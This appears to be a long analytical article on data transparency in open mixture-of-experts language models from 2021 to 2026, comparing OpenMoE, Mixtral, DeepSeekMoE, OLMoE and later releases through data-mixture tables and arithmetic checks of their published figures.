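In May 2023, a small team led by Fuzhao Xue at the National University of Singapore began work on OpenMoE. The team wanted to show in detail how to train an MoE model that generates text one token at a time, to study how its router behaves, and to make later projects easier. In a post of 21 August 2023, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2023) said they would share models before they were finished so that others could join in. The team released the first checkpoints, along with the data and code, the next day. The 8-billion-parameter model finished training that November, according to the OpenMoE model card.

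OpenMoE has three sizes. The smallest, with 650 million parameters, was for debugging. The 8B model has 8.7 billion parameters, of which about 2.1 billion are active (2.6 billion with the input table), and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The 34B model has about 6 billion active parameters. The team had the resources to train it on only 200 billion tokens and treated it as a test of whether the design would scale. They also made a chat version of the 8B model by training it further on users' conversations with GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection, so OpenMoE's use of another company's outputs was public knowledge.

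Xue and colleagues published the share of training drawn from every source, including each part of RedPajama:

| Source | 8B model, first 780 billion tokens | 8B model, afterwards | 34B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (code) | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| RedPajama: GitHub (code) | 2.25% | 5% | 5% |
| RedPajama: Common Crawl | 33.5% | 43.5% | 33% |
| RedPajama: C4 | 7.5% | 15% | 15% |
| RedPajama: books | 2.25% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
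| RedPajama: Wikipedia | 2.25% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| RedPajama: scientific papers | 1.25% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| RedPajama: Stack Exchange | 1% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Additional English Wikipedia | 0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| **All code** | **52.25%** | **15%** | **35%** |

The team used so much code because they expected it to improve step-by-step reasoning and because it is more precise than ordinary language. Their own evidence for this choice was weak. When they removed code from the smallest model's training, its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. Both scores are close to zero, and the team warned that such results might not carry over to larger models.

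For the first 780 billion tokens, the model trained mainly on UL2, a mix of gap-filling tasks. It improved quickly at first and then hardly at all, so the team switched to ordinary next-token prediction and cut the share of code at the same time. The model's accuracy at predicting tokens dropped sharply. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to both changes, because next-token prediction is harder and code, with its many line breaks and tabs, is unusually easy to predict. They can't say how much each change contributed because they made them together.

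The five intermediate checkpoints of the 8B model help only a little here. The team had limited storage, so it saved a checkpoint every 200 billion tokens. The last checkpoint before the change is at 600 billion tokens, and the one at 800 billion had trained on the new mixture for only 20 billion tokens.

### Checking the published figures

With the mixture table, a reader can check other numbers in the paper without downloading any text. Xue and colleagues report that the 8B model trained on 456 billion tokens of code. The two phases of training lasted 780 billion and 320 billion tokens, so in billions the total should be:

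$$0.5225 \times 780 + 0.15 \times 320 = 407.6 + 48.0 = 455.6$$

This rounds to the published figure. The paper gives the later share of code as 15%, but in one place as 20%. The 15% is almost certainly right, because 20% would make the total about 472 billion. The 34B model's figures are also consistent, since 35% of 200 billion tokens is the 70 billion that the team reports.

The paper's token counts are also inconsistent. The table of training settings lists 2,048 sequences per step, 2,048 tokens per sequence and 500,000 steps for the 8B model, which comes to about 2.1 trillion tokens, nearly twice the 1.1 trillion given in the rest of the paper. Elsewhere the team equates 390,000 steps with 780 billion tokens, or two million per step, about half what the settings imply. Either one setting is wrong or the team counted tokens in an unusual way.

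These sums can show whether the published numbers agree with one another, but they can't show that the model trained on the listed text. The checks are still useful, and a reader of the Llama 2 paper couldn't make them.

### OpenMoE's results and mistakes

OpenMoE was weak even by the standards of 2023. The 8B model scored about 26.2% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. Xue and colleagues wrote that the model was almost guessing at random.

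The OpenMoE paper compares its model mainly with two small dense models, OpenLLaMA-3B and TinyLLaMA-1.1B, whose training used more computation. On 13 mostly text-based tests, OpenMoE averaged 46.1, below OpenLLaMA's 48.7 and about level with TinyLLaMA's 45.9. It did better on TriviaQA, scoring 32.7% against OpenLLaMA's 29.7% and TinyLLaMA's 11.2%. It also came first at writing short programs, with 9.8%, but OpenLLaMA scored zero because its tokenizer merges consecutive spaces, which breaks Python code. As a chatbot, OpenMoE gave the best first replies of the three but fell behind OpenLLaMA on second replies.

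The published data mixture helps readers interpret OpenMoE's TriviaQA score. Xue and colleagues take the result as a sign that a model with more total parameters can store more facts. The difference might instead come from the training data, since many TriviaQA answers are in Wikipedia and OpenMoE trained on 58 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, against OpenLLaMA's 24 billion. But in the same table, TinyLLaMA trained on 75 billion tokens of Wikipedia and scored only 11.2%, while the 34B OpenMoE trained on 14 billion and scored 31.3%. The parameter explanation therefore seems better, though the models differ in too many ways to settle it.

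The team devoted a section of the paper to what they would do differently. They thought that training on more than 50% code had probably harmed the model's work with text. They suggested around 30%, but said they had no precise answer and lacked the resources for the experiments to find one. They also regretted their choice of tokenizer. Its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens was meant to serve many languages, but the training text was mostly English and code, so the model used computation on tokens that were seldom needed. They had expected the tokenizer to encode code more compactly too, but it didn't. In an appendix, they added that the components of the model's attention layers were probably too large.

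Some of OpenMoE's weakness was outside the team's control. Xue and colleagues note that few open corpora existed in May 2023 and that larger, cleaner ones appeared soon afterwards. Developers of stronger MoE models began releasing weights in December 2023, mostly without the training data, and the OpenMoE team conceded that those models were much better than its own.

### What happened to the public corpora

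Anyone who tried to rebuild these training sets now would run into trouble with four of the sources.

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT compiled **BookCorpus** in 2015 from free books on Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. They later stopped distributing it and told people to collect the books from Smashwords themselves. Doing so does not reproduce the original, because authors withdraw books, revise them or start charging for them. Unofficial copies still circulate, but there is no longer an official copy to check them against.

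Two Google researchers, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, made the **CC-Stories** corpus in 2018 by picking the Common Crawl pages that shared the most word sequences with questions from common-sense tests. Their public copy later went offline. Others can repeat the method, but small differences in processing would change which pages they select.

BookCorpus and CC-Stories supplied 35 of the 453 gigabytes of training data for Meta's MoE models, or about 8%. A model trained on the rest would probably behave much the same. The loss of CC-Stories is more serious for anyone checking whether the training data contained test answers, because they would want to search it first. Its pages resemble Winograd schemas, a kind of common-sense puzzle, and one of the tests FAIR used, WinoGrande, consists of such puzzles.

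The books in RedPajama came from Books3 and from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright. In August 2023, the month of OpenMoE's first release, the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The RedPajama project then removed it too. Based on the published shares, about 38 billion of the tokens used to train OpenMoE's 8B model, or 3.5%, came from RedPajama's books. Anyone rebuilding the corpus would need to replace most of those books with others.

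BigCode, the project behind the code collection The Stack, lets programmers check whether their code is included and ask for its removal. The collection has therefore changed by design, as BigCode publishes new versions without the removed code. Its terms require everyone who has downloaded The Stack to move to the latest usable version, so keeping an old copy to repeat OpenMoE's training would break them.

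The Stack supplied about 422 billion of the 8B model's tokens, or 38%. The removed files are probably a small fraction of that, but OpenMoE's mixture table doesn't give The Stack's version number, so an outsider can't easily work out which files are missing.

OpenMoE's training data could be fully or almost fully rebuilt for a short time at most. The paper still gives the same recipe, but anyone who follows it today will get different text because some of the original data is gone. This hardly matters for training a similar model, but it may prevent someone from finding out whether a particular book or test question was in the data.

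The reasons for removal were mostly good. Writers had not agreed to have their books copied, and programmers who opt out of The Stack expect their code to be removed from it. Developers could have avoided some of the loss by uploading their exact training text, but a complete copy would have included Books3, and its host would have faced the same complaint.

An easier precaution is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, a short code computed from its text that changes if even one character does. The fingerprints don't reveal the text. A researcher with the full text of a book could compute its fingerprint and look for it in the published list, even after the corpus had gone offline. The method works only for exact copies, so it would miss a test question quoted inside a longer web page.

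## December 2023 to December 2024: released weights, undisclosed data

Companies and research groups released at least 17 MoE language models for download between December 2023 and December 2024. The developers of 13 of them disclosed neither the sources of the training text nor the share drawn from each. The developers of Arctic and JetMoE described their data mixtures but did not release the text. LLaMA-MoE's developers trained it on public text, starting from weights that Meta had trained on undisclosed text. OLMoE was the only model released with its full training corpus.

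For several of these 13 models, the developer listed kinds of text, such as web pages, code and books. Such a list would fit almost any language model, so on the four-grade scale the data counts as undisclosed unless the developer also gave the shares of the main kinds or named the datasets.

### Mixtral 8x7B

On 8 December 2023, Mistral AI tweeted a file-sharing link to 87 gigabytes of weights for a new model, Mixtral 8x7B, with no explanation, as the programmer Simon Willison recounted in *Mixtral of experts*. Three days later, the company published its own post, also called *Mixtral of experts* (Mistral AI, 2023), which described the training text only as "extracted from the open Web".

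A paper, *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), followed in January 2024. It includes a full table of architecture settings but no count of training tokens. Jiang and colleagues wrote only that the training text was multilingual, with a significantly higher share of multilingual text than for Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model. Outsiders could not calculate that share because Mistral AI had not disclosed the earlier model's data either. In October 2023, a user asked about that data in the Hugging Face thread *What was the dataset used to pretrain Mistral-7B?*, and an employee replied that it was not public.

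With 13 billion active parameters, Mixtral matched or beat the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most tests, and its chat version led the open-weight models in a public ranking in December 2023. Mistral AI kept the training data and training code private. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence and contributed code to vLLM, a program for running language models, so that people could use Mixtral with only open-source software.

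*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats Mixtral as a milestone for this reason, but it goes too far in including "community reproduction" among the things Mixtral made possible. Outsiders could run Mixtral, fine-tune it and copy its architecture, but they could not repeat its pretraining without the training text, or even train on the same amount of text without a token count.

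Jiang and colleagues fed Mixtral text from different parts of the Pile and recorded which experts the router chose. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers went to nearly the same mix of experts, although the researchers had expected some experts to specialise by subject. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. Anyone with the weights and the Pile can repeat this measurement, but people outside Mistral AI cannot find out whether Mixtral had already been trained on the Pile, or whether a different mix of subjects in training would have produced more specialised experts.

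Mistral AI has since explained on an undated help page, *Does Mistral disclose its training datasets?*, that it does not disclose them, to protect its intellectual property and "maintain model quality". The second reason is hard to follow, since publishing a corpus can't make a finished model worse, and the company doesn't elaborate.

### LLaMA-MoE

In the same month, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities released LLaMA-MoE. To avoid the cost of training an MoE model from scratch, they converted Meta's dense Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-MoE*, describe the model's construction and training data as transparent, but this is true only of the work they did themselves.

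1. Each block of Llama 2 has a feed-forward network with 11,008 internal units. The team divided the units at random into 8 or 16 equal groups, and each group became an expert. Random division worked better than three more elaborate methods.
2. They added a router to each block, which picks two or four of the experts for each token.
3. They scaled up the output of the chosen experts to make up for the missing ones. With two of eight experts running, for example, they multiplied it by four.
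4. The conversion damaged the model, so they trained it on another 200 billion tokens to recover its abilities.

The 200 billion tokens came from SlimPajama, a cleaned public version of RedPajama with 627 billion tokens. The team filtered out non-fluent web text and published its code, so others could rebuild this part of the training data.

They also tested four ways of setting the shares of SlimPajama's seven sources, training on 30 billion tokens with each method. One used the shares Meta had published for LLaMA 1. They could not try the shares for Llama 2, the model they were extending, because Meta had never published them. In the end they used fixed shares from Sheared-LLaMA, another model made by cutting down Llama 2.

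Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens from sources it did not name, so the public text makes up 200 billion of about 2.2 trillion tokens, or 9%. An outsider who wants to know whether LLaMA-MoE has seen a certain book can search only that 9%.

The other 91% clearly still matters. The best version of LLaMA-MoE averaged 57.7 on 11 tests, while OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a dense model with about as many active parameters, averaged 55.6 after being trained from scratch on about a trillion tokens. LLaMA-MoE could hardly have done better with a fifth as much new text unless it had kept a good deal of what Llama 2 had learned. It did not keep everything, though, as it scored 26.8% on the MMLU exam questions, little better than guessing, while the original Llama 2 scores about 45%.

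The same problem affects any MoE model that is upcycled, that is, built from an already trained dense model. Such a model has two sets of training data, and a developer who discloses only the newer set leaves out most of the data the model learned from. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2-57B and the Chinese company Kunlun's Skywork-MoE, all from 2024, also began as dense models.

### DeepSeekMoE

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its first MoE model in January 2024. It has 16.4 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus it built itself. The text was mainly English and Chinese and included web pages, mathematics, code and published literature. The paper does not give the proportions of each, name the sources or explain how the company filtered the text.

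To test the new architecture fairly, the DeepSeekMoE paper compares its model with DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens of the same corpus. It also compares the model with Llama 2 7B, which was trained on the same amount of different text. Together, the two comparisons give a rough idea of how much the data mattered.

| Test | Llama 2 7B (dense, Meta's text) | DeepSeek 7B (dense, DeepSeek's text) | DeepSeekMoE 16B (MoE, DeepSeek's text) |
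|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese idioms (CHID) | 37.9 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 14.6 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63.8 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 45.8 | 48.2 | 45.0 |

On Chinese idioms, the two dense models are 51 points apart, while the dense and MoE models trained on DeepSeek's text are 0.1 apart. Programming shows a similar pattern. Architecture seems to matter more for trivia, where the MoE model scored five points higher, and for exam questions, where it scored three lower. The two dense models differ in more than their text, so these gaps don't measure the effect of data exactly. But Dai and colleagues attribute the MoE model's lead over Llama 2 in mathematics and code to its corpus containing more of both.

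A reader can't find out how much larger it was. Only DeepSeek can exactly repeat the more useful of the two comparisons, because it required training both models on the same private text. That comparison is the basis for the main scientific claim, that the MoE model does about as well as the dense one with 40% of the computation.

### Grok-1 and the releases of spring 2024

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 under Apache 2.0. With 314 billion parameters, it was far larger than Mixtral. The announcement, xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), describes the training data as "a large amount of text data". Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, remarked on the same day that this was all anyone knew.

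xAI's model card for the chatbot version of Grok-1 lists internet text up to the third quarter of 2023 and data from its "AI Tutors", the people it employs to improve the model's answers. But xAI released an earlier checkpoint, from before any fine-tuning, which may not have been trained on the tutors' data.

Three more companies released MoE models in the last week of March. Databricks, a data-management company, trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. It estimated that this data was at least twice as good, token for token, as the data used for its earlier MPT models. In 2023, MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, had published a table naming the datasets used to train MPT-7B. Databricks published no such table for DBRX, so outsiders can't test the estimate.

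Alibaba released Qwen1.5-MoE without disclosing the sources of its training data or the number of training tokens. AI21 Labs wrote that it had trained Jamba on its own collection of web pages, books and code, last updated in March 2024.

Mistral AI released a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, in April 2024. It again tweeted a link first, as Willison noted in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, and published a blog post about the model a week later. The post, *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024), has a section headed "Truly open" that describes Apache 2.0 as the most permissive open-source licence. The post does not mention the training data, so "open" refers only to what people may do with the weights.

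### Arctic and JetMoE

Two developers described their data mixtures in April 2024. Snowflake trained Arctic on 3.5 trillion tokens in three phases. The first phase used one trillion tokens to teach general skills. The next two, of 1.5 trillion and one trillion tokens, put more weight on skills that business customers wanted, such as writing code and database queries. Snowflake published the composition of each phase and a separate post about its approach to data. These are useful for planning a similar training run, but Snowflake did not release the text it had prepared.

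A small team led by Yikang Shen built JetMoE to show that a useful model could be trained for less than $100,000. It has 8.5 billion parameters, of which 2.2 billion are active. The team used only public datasets, including the web collection RefinedWeb and the code collection used to train StarCoder. They named the datasets and gave each one's share of the training mix in both phases. The first phase used a trillion tokens, and the second used 250 billion tokens that included more high-quality text.

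Naming the datasets is more useful than describing private text because an outsider can download them and search for a test question. If the question isn't there, it probably wasn't in JetMoE's pretraining data. A match would be less conclusive because the team used only samples of some datasets.

Muennighoff and colleagues still give JetMoE only partial marks for data and code. The JetMoE team described its data mixture but didn't release it. The team also shared its version of MegaBlocks, a library for running experts efficiently, but not the training program built around it. Like LLaMA 1 a year earlier, JetMoE therefore can't quite be rebuilt from what was released. All the source data is public, but outsiders would have to write some of the processing steps themselves.

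JetMoE is also evidence that developers could build a good small model without secret data. In tests by Muennighoff and colleagues, it scored 49.1% on MMLU, ahead of DeepSeekMoE's 45.5%, although it had fewer active parameters and was trained on 1.25 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Qwen1.5-MoE scored much higher, at 62.4%, but Alibaba disclosed so little about the model that nobody outside the company can tell whether the advantage came from better text, more text or something else.

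### May to December 2024

The remaining weights-only releases of 2024 came from larger companies, which mostly stated how much text they had used.

| Model | Developer and month | What the developer disclosed about the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek, May | 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12% more Chinese than English |
| Skywork-MoE | Kunlun, June | A condensed part of the company's own SkyPile corpus |
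| Qwen2-57B | Alibaba, June | 4.5 trillion tokens, on top of those used for a 7-billion-parameter dense model |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Microsoft, August | 4.9 trillion tokens, 10% of them multilingual, from filtered public documents and synthetic text |
| Hunyuan-Large | Tencent, November | 7 trillion tokens, nearly 1.5 trillion of them synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December | 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, code and languages than DeepSeek-V2 |

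Skywork-MoE is a borderline case. Kunlun had put 150 billion tokens of SkyPile online in 2023, so outsiders could read a sample of the kind of text used in training, but they could not tell which parts of SkyPile the company had chosen for the model.

DeepSeek described the data for DeepSeek-V3 by comparing it with the data for DeepSeek-V2. Mistral AI had likewise compared Mixtral's data with Mistral 7B's, and Databricks had compared DBRX's with MPT's. Readers outside these companies don't know what the earlier datasets contained, so "more mathematics" could mean a rise from 2% to 4% of the data or from 10% to 30%.

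The synthetic text in the training data of Phi-3.5-MoE and Hunyuan-Large makes that data even harder to reconstruct. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens, about a fifth of the total. An outsider can collect web pages similar to the ones a company used, but synthetic text exists only where the developer stored it. To produce similar text, an outsider would need the model that generated the original, its prompts and the rules for discarding bad results.

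### Two earlier lists of open MoE models

The first list comparing some of these releases is a table in an appendix to the OpenMoE paper, where Xue and colleagues list six models in order of release. They mark Switch Transformer, Meta's MoE language models, OpenMoE and LLaMA-MoE as reproducible, and Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE as not. The table doesn't define "reproducible", but their comments show that they judged it by whether the training data was public. They write that "we have no idea about how things happened" with Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, which were trained on in-house data.

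The table marks LLaMA-MoE "yes" only because Xue and colleagues chose to count the data from its continued training and ignore Llama 2's, as they openly state. They also give its dataset size as 200 billion tokens, but they define dataset size as one full pass through the corpus, so the figure should be about 627 billion, the size of SlimPajama. The "yes" for Meta's models is also a little generous, since the official source for one of the six corpora had already stopped distributing it. NLLB-MoE is missing from the table, perhaps because it is a translation model.

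The second list is the audit in the OLMoE paper of September 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues gave 14 models a full mark, a partial mark or no mark on each of four parts of a release. Weights earn a full mark if they have an open-source licence and a partial mark if they have the developer's own, more restrictive licence. Data earns a full mark if outsiders can download or recreate it, and a partial mark if the developer only describes the mixture.

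| Part of the release | Full mark | Partial mark | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Data | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Training code | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Logs | 1 | 0 | 13 |

OpenMoE and OLMoE both received full marks for data, so the audit doesn't distinguish data that others can rebuild from data that was released. The difference mattered because part of OpenMoE's corpus had already gone offline when the audit appeared. The auditors had an interest in the result because they built OLMoE, the only model with full marks in every row, but anyone can check the marks by looking for the files.

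Muennighoff and colleagues left out Switch Transformer because it was more than three years old and differed too much from recent models. They give no reason for leaving out LLaMA-MoE, Meta's MoE models, or Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which was released two weeks before their paper. They cite but do not assess Yuan 2.0-M32, a Chinese MoE model from May 2024.

Two of the sizes in the audit's headings are wrong. It lists DeepSeekMoE at 14 billion parameters, although its developers give 16.4 billion, and the smaller Mixtral at 42 billion instead of 46.7 billion. The settings that Jiang and colleagues published are enough to settle the second case. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, and every expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers. The experts alone therefore hold

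$$32 \times 8 \times 3 \times 4096 \times 14336 \approx 45.1 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Attention and the token tables add another 1.6 billion, which makes 46.7 billion.

The number of active parameters in Grok-1 is less certain. xAI stated that 25% of the weights are active for each token, which would be about 79 billion. Canada's Vector Institute gives that figure in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, but the audit gives 86 billion. The higher figure is probably better, because each token passes through the parts outside the experts as well as the two of eight experts that the router picks. If the experts hold 304 billion parameters and the other parts 10 billion, each token uses 76 billion from the experts plus the other 10 billion, or 86 billion in total.

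### Open MoE releases from 2021 to 2024

The table below combines the two lists, with these corrections, and adds the models missing from them. B stands for billion, T stands for trillion, and a dash means that the developer gave no figure. The active sizes of Meta's first two entries are estimates based on the published sizes and computation.

| Released | Model | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Licence for the weights | Data grade | Training code and logs |
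|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2021 | Switch Transformer | 1.6T / 1.5B | Corpus of 156B | Apache 2.0 | Rebuildable | Code |
| Dec 2021 | Meta's MoE language models | 1.1T / about 8.7B | Corpus of 112B | Research use | Mostly rebuildable | Code |
| Mid-2022 | NLLB-MoE | 54.5B / about 3.7B | Over 18B sentence pairs | Non-commercial | Partly rebuildable | Code |
| Aug 2023 | OpenMoE 8B | 8.7B / 2.6B | 1.1T | Apache 2.0 | Rebuildable | Code |
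| Dec 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7B / 12.9B | – | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Neither |
| Dec 2023 | LLaMA-MoE | 6.7B / 3.0B to 3.5B | 200B, after Llama 2's 2T | Llama 2 terms | Rebuildable for the 200B, undisclosed for the 2T | Code |
| Jan 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | 16.4B / 2.8B | 2T | Custom | Undisclosed (kinds of text listed) | Neither |
| Mar 2024 | Grok-1 | 314B / 79B to 86B | – | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Neither |
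| Mar 2024 | DBRX | 132B / 36B | 12T | Custom | Undisclosed (kinds listed) | Neither |
| Mar 2024 | Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3B / 2.7B | – | Custom | Undisclosed | Neither |
| Mar 2024 | Jamba | 52B / 12B | – | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed (kinds listed) | Neither |
| Apr 2024 | JetMoE | 8.5B / 2.2B | 1.25T | Apache 2.0 | Described (public sources) | Part of the code |
| Apr 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | 141B / 39B | – | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Neither |
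| Apr 2024 | Arctic | 480B / 17B | 3.5T | Apache 2.0 | Described | Neither |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 236B / 21B | 8.1T | Custom | Undisclosed (language ratio given) | Neither |
| Jun 2024 | Skywork-MoE | 146B / 22B | – | Custom | Undisclosed (corpus named) | Neither |
| Jun 2024 | Qwen2-57B | 57B / 14B | 4.5T, after a dense model's | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed | Neither |
| Aug 2024 | Phi-3.5-MoE | 42B / 6.6B | 4.9T | MIT | Undisclosed (kinds listed) | Neither |
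| Sep 2024 | OLMoE | 6.9B / 1.3B | 5.1T | Apache 2.0 | Released | Code and logs |
| Nov 2024 | Hunyuan-Large | 389B / 52B | 7T | Custom | Undisclosed (synthetic share given) | Fine-tuning code |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | Custom | Undisclosed (kinds listed) | Neither |

Outsiders could rebuild at least part of the training text for all four releases before December 2023. Among releases from that month on, they could do so only for OLMoE and for the small public portion of LLaMA-MoE's text.

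Disclosure also varies with model size. JetMoE, LLaMA-MoE and OLMoE all have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Of the ten models with more than 50 billion parameters released from December 2023 onwards, only Arctic has a described data mixture, and none has data that outsiders can download or rebuild. At the end of 2024, a researcher who wanted to study a very large MoE model together with its training text would have had to go back to the models Google and Meta released in 2021.

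### Later models from the same developers

Mistral AI's practice had not changed by December 2025, when it released Mistral Large 3, an MoE model with 675 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open such releases are, still relied on the company's 2023 paper about Mistral 7B in its entry for the new model, and its assessors complained that the paper gives no details about the pretraining datasets. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, also from December 2025, the company scored zero on both naming its main sources of licensed data and disclosing what it had paid them.

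Alibaba disclosed much more about its Qwen3 models of April 2025 than it had about Qwen1.5-MoE. It reported 36 trillion training tokens in 119 languages, and said it had used one of its own models to extract text from scanned documents and others to write synthetic mathematics and code. It still published neither a list of sources nor their shares. DeepSeek's disclosure scores have fallen in its later reports, and it released DeepSeek-V4 without the training text.

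Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a detailed report on Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter MoE model from July 2025, without disclosing the training data. It trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reference material. The report describes an experiment in which a model reworded passages so that training could reuse them without exact repetition. With ten rewritten versions of each passage, accuracy on a test of short factual questions was about 29%, compared with 24% after ten passes through the original text. Other developers can apply the method to their own text, but Moonshot hasn't disclosed which texts it rewrote. It has also withheld the training text of its newer Kimi K3.

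OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of MoE models under Apache 2.0. The larger has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. OpenAI described the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, and said it had filtered out dangerous material about biology and related subjects. Outsiders can test whether the models lack that knowledge, but they can't check what the filter removed or missed. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-2's data when it released that model in 2019, explaining how it chose the web pages and publishing a sample of them.

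## September 2024 onward: mixture-of-experts models released with their data

In September 2024, Ai2 released OLMoE along with all its pretraining text. Other developers have since published larger MoE models with most or all of their data, usually by naming public collections that outsiders can download and combine. In 2026, the best of these models scored close to open-weight MoE models with a similar number of active parameters. But the largest one in the table below has 67 billion total parameters, while Mistral Large 4 has more than a trillion.

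| Released | Model and developer | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Data grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2024 | OLMoE (Ai2) | 6.9B / 1.3B | 5.1T | Released |
| May 2025 | FLAME-MoE (Carnegie Mellon University) | Seven sizes, up to 1.7B active | – | Rebuildable |
| Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 31.6B / 3.2B | 25T | Mostly released |
| 2026 | Marco-MoE | – | – | Depends on the dense model it started from |
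| Jul 2026 | Soofi S (German consortium) | 31.6B / 3.2B | 26.7T | About 99% rebuildable |
| Sep 2026 | Instella-MoE (AMD) | 16B / 2.8B | 7.1T | Mostly rebuildable |
| Oct 2026 | Marin Snowball (Open Athena) | 67B / 2B | 10T | Rebuildable, according to its developer |

### OLMoE's training text

Ai2 developed OLMoE with the company Contextual AI. Muennighoff and colleagues assembled its training corpus, which has seven sources, from two earlier open projects, DCLM and Ai2's Dolma.

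| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Filtered web pages from Common Crawl | 3,860 | 94.9% |
| StarCoder | Program code | 101 | 2.5% |
| peS2o | Scientific papers | 57.2 | 1.4% |
| Preprints | Scientific papers | 21.1 | 0.5% |
| OpenWebMath | Web pages about mathematics | 12.7 | 0.3% |
| Algebraic Stack | Mathematical code and proofs | 12.6 | 0.3% |
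| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | English reference text | 3.7 | 0.1% |

The corpus contains about 4.06 trillion tokens in 3.1 billion documents. Its only book collection is Wikibooks, a set of free online textbooks, so Ai2 avoided the copyright problems that Books3 had caused for earlier open corpora.

The team filtered this text again before training. It removed documents from every source if they contained a run of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 or more times in a row. It also removed code from GitHub projects with fewer than two stars, and code files in which one word made up more than 30% of the text or two words made up more than half.

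Ai2 trained the model on 5.133 trillion tokens, or 1.26 passes through the corpus, so about a quarter of the documents were used twice. Ai2 shuffled the documents at the start of each pass and again before the last 100 billion tokens.

Ai2 saved 244 checkpoints of OLMoE, one every 5,000 steps, or roughly every 21 billion tokens. The earlier OpenMoE came with six, and the other 12 MoE models that Muennighoff and colleagues compared came with a single set of weights each. Researchers can use OLMoE's checkpoints and corpus to find when an ability appeared and what kinds of text the model had trained on by then.

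Ai2 also published the training code and logs. It used two licences for the release, Apache 2.0 and ODC-By 1.0. ODC-By is a database licence that requires users to credit the source. It covers the collection as a whole and grants no new rights to the individual web pages in it, most of which still belong to their authors.

The fine-tuning data is also public. It consists of about 608,000 instruction examples from five named datasets and 60,800 pairs of better and worse answers. The team added extra mathematics at this stage because the pretraining corpus contained so little. Readers can easily check this, since the two mathematics sources supply only 0.6% of the corpus. OLMoE's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 3.0% to 40.5% after instruction tuning.

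### OLMoE's results in 2024

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the tests themselves, using the same setup for OLMoE and its rivals. For the pretrained models, the table gives the MMLU exam score and the average over six tests, including MMLU. For the fine-tuned versions, it gives the average over seven tests.

| Model | Active parameters | Data grade | MMLU | Six tests, pretrained | Seven tests, fine-tuned |
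|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1.3B | Released | 54.1 | 71.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMoE 8B | 2.6B | Rebuildable | 27.4 | 44.5 | – |
| JetMoE | 2.2B | Described | 49.1 | 70.9 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2.9B | Undisclosed | 45.5 | 69.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 2.7B | Undisclosed | 62.4 | 77.5 | 57.3 |

OLMoE outperformed DeepSeekMoE with less than half the active parameters. The pretrained Qwen1.5-MoE was clearly better than OLMoE, but the two performed about equally after fine-tuning. Good dense models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also outperformed OLMoE. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 66.9 on MMLU. OLMoE was therefore strong for the compute it needed to run, but not one of the strongest models available in 2024. It did far better than OpenMoE, which a year earlier had been the best example of an MoE language model with open data.

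OLMoE matched or beat Ai2's own dense 7-billion-parameter model with less than half the training computation. The OLMoE paper attributes this to changes in both data and design. Both models were released with their training text, so anyone can try to separate the two causes.

### Three successors

In May 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released FLAME-MoE, a family of seven research models with 38 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. Each MoE layer has 64 experts, of which eight process each token along with two shared experts. The researchers published the data pipelines, training scripts, logs and checkpoints. Because the seven models share one design, others can use them to test whether a finding about routing holds as a model grows, which they can't do with OLMoE because it comes in only one size.

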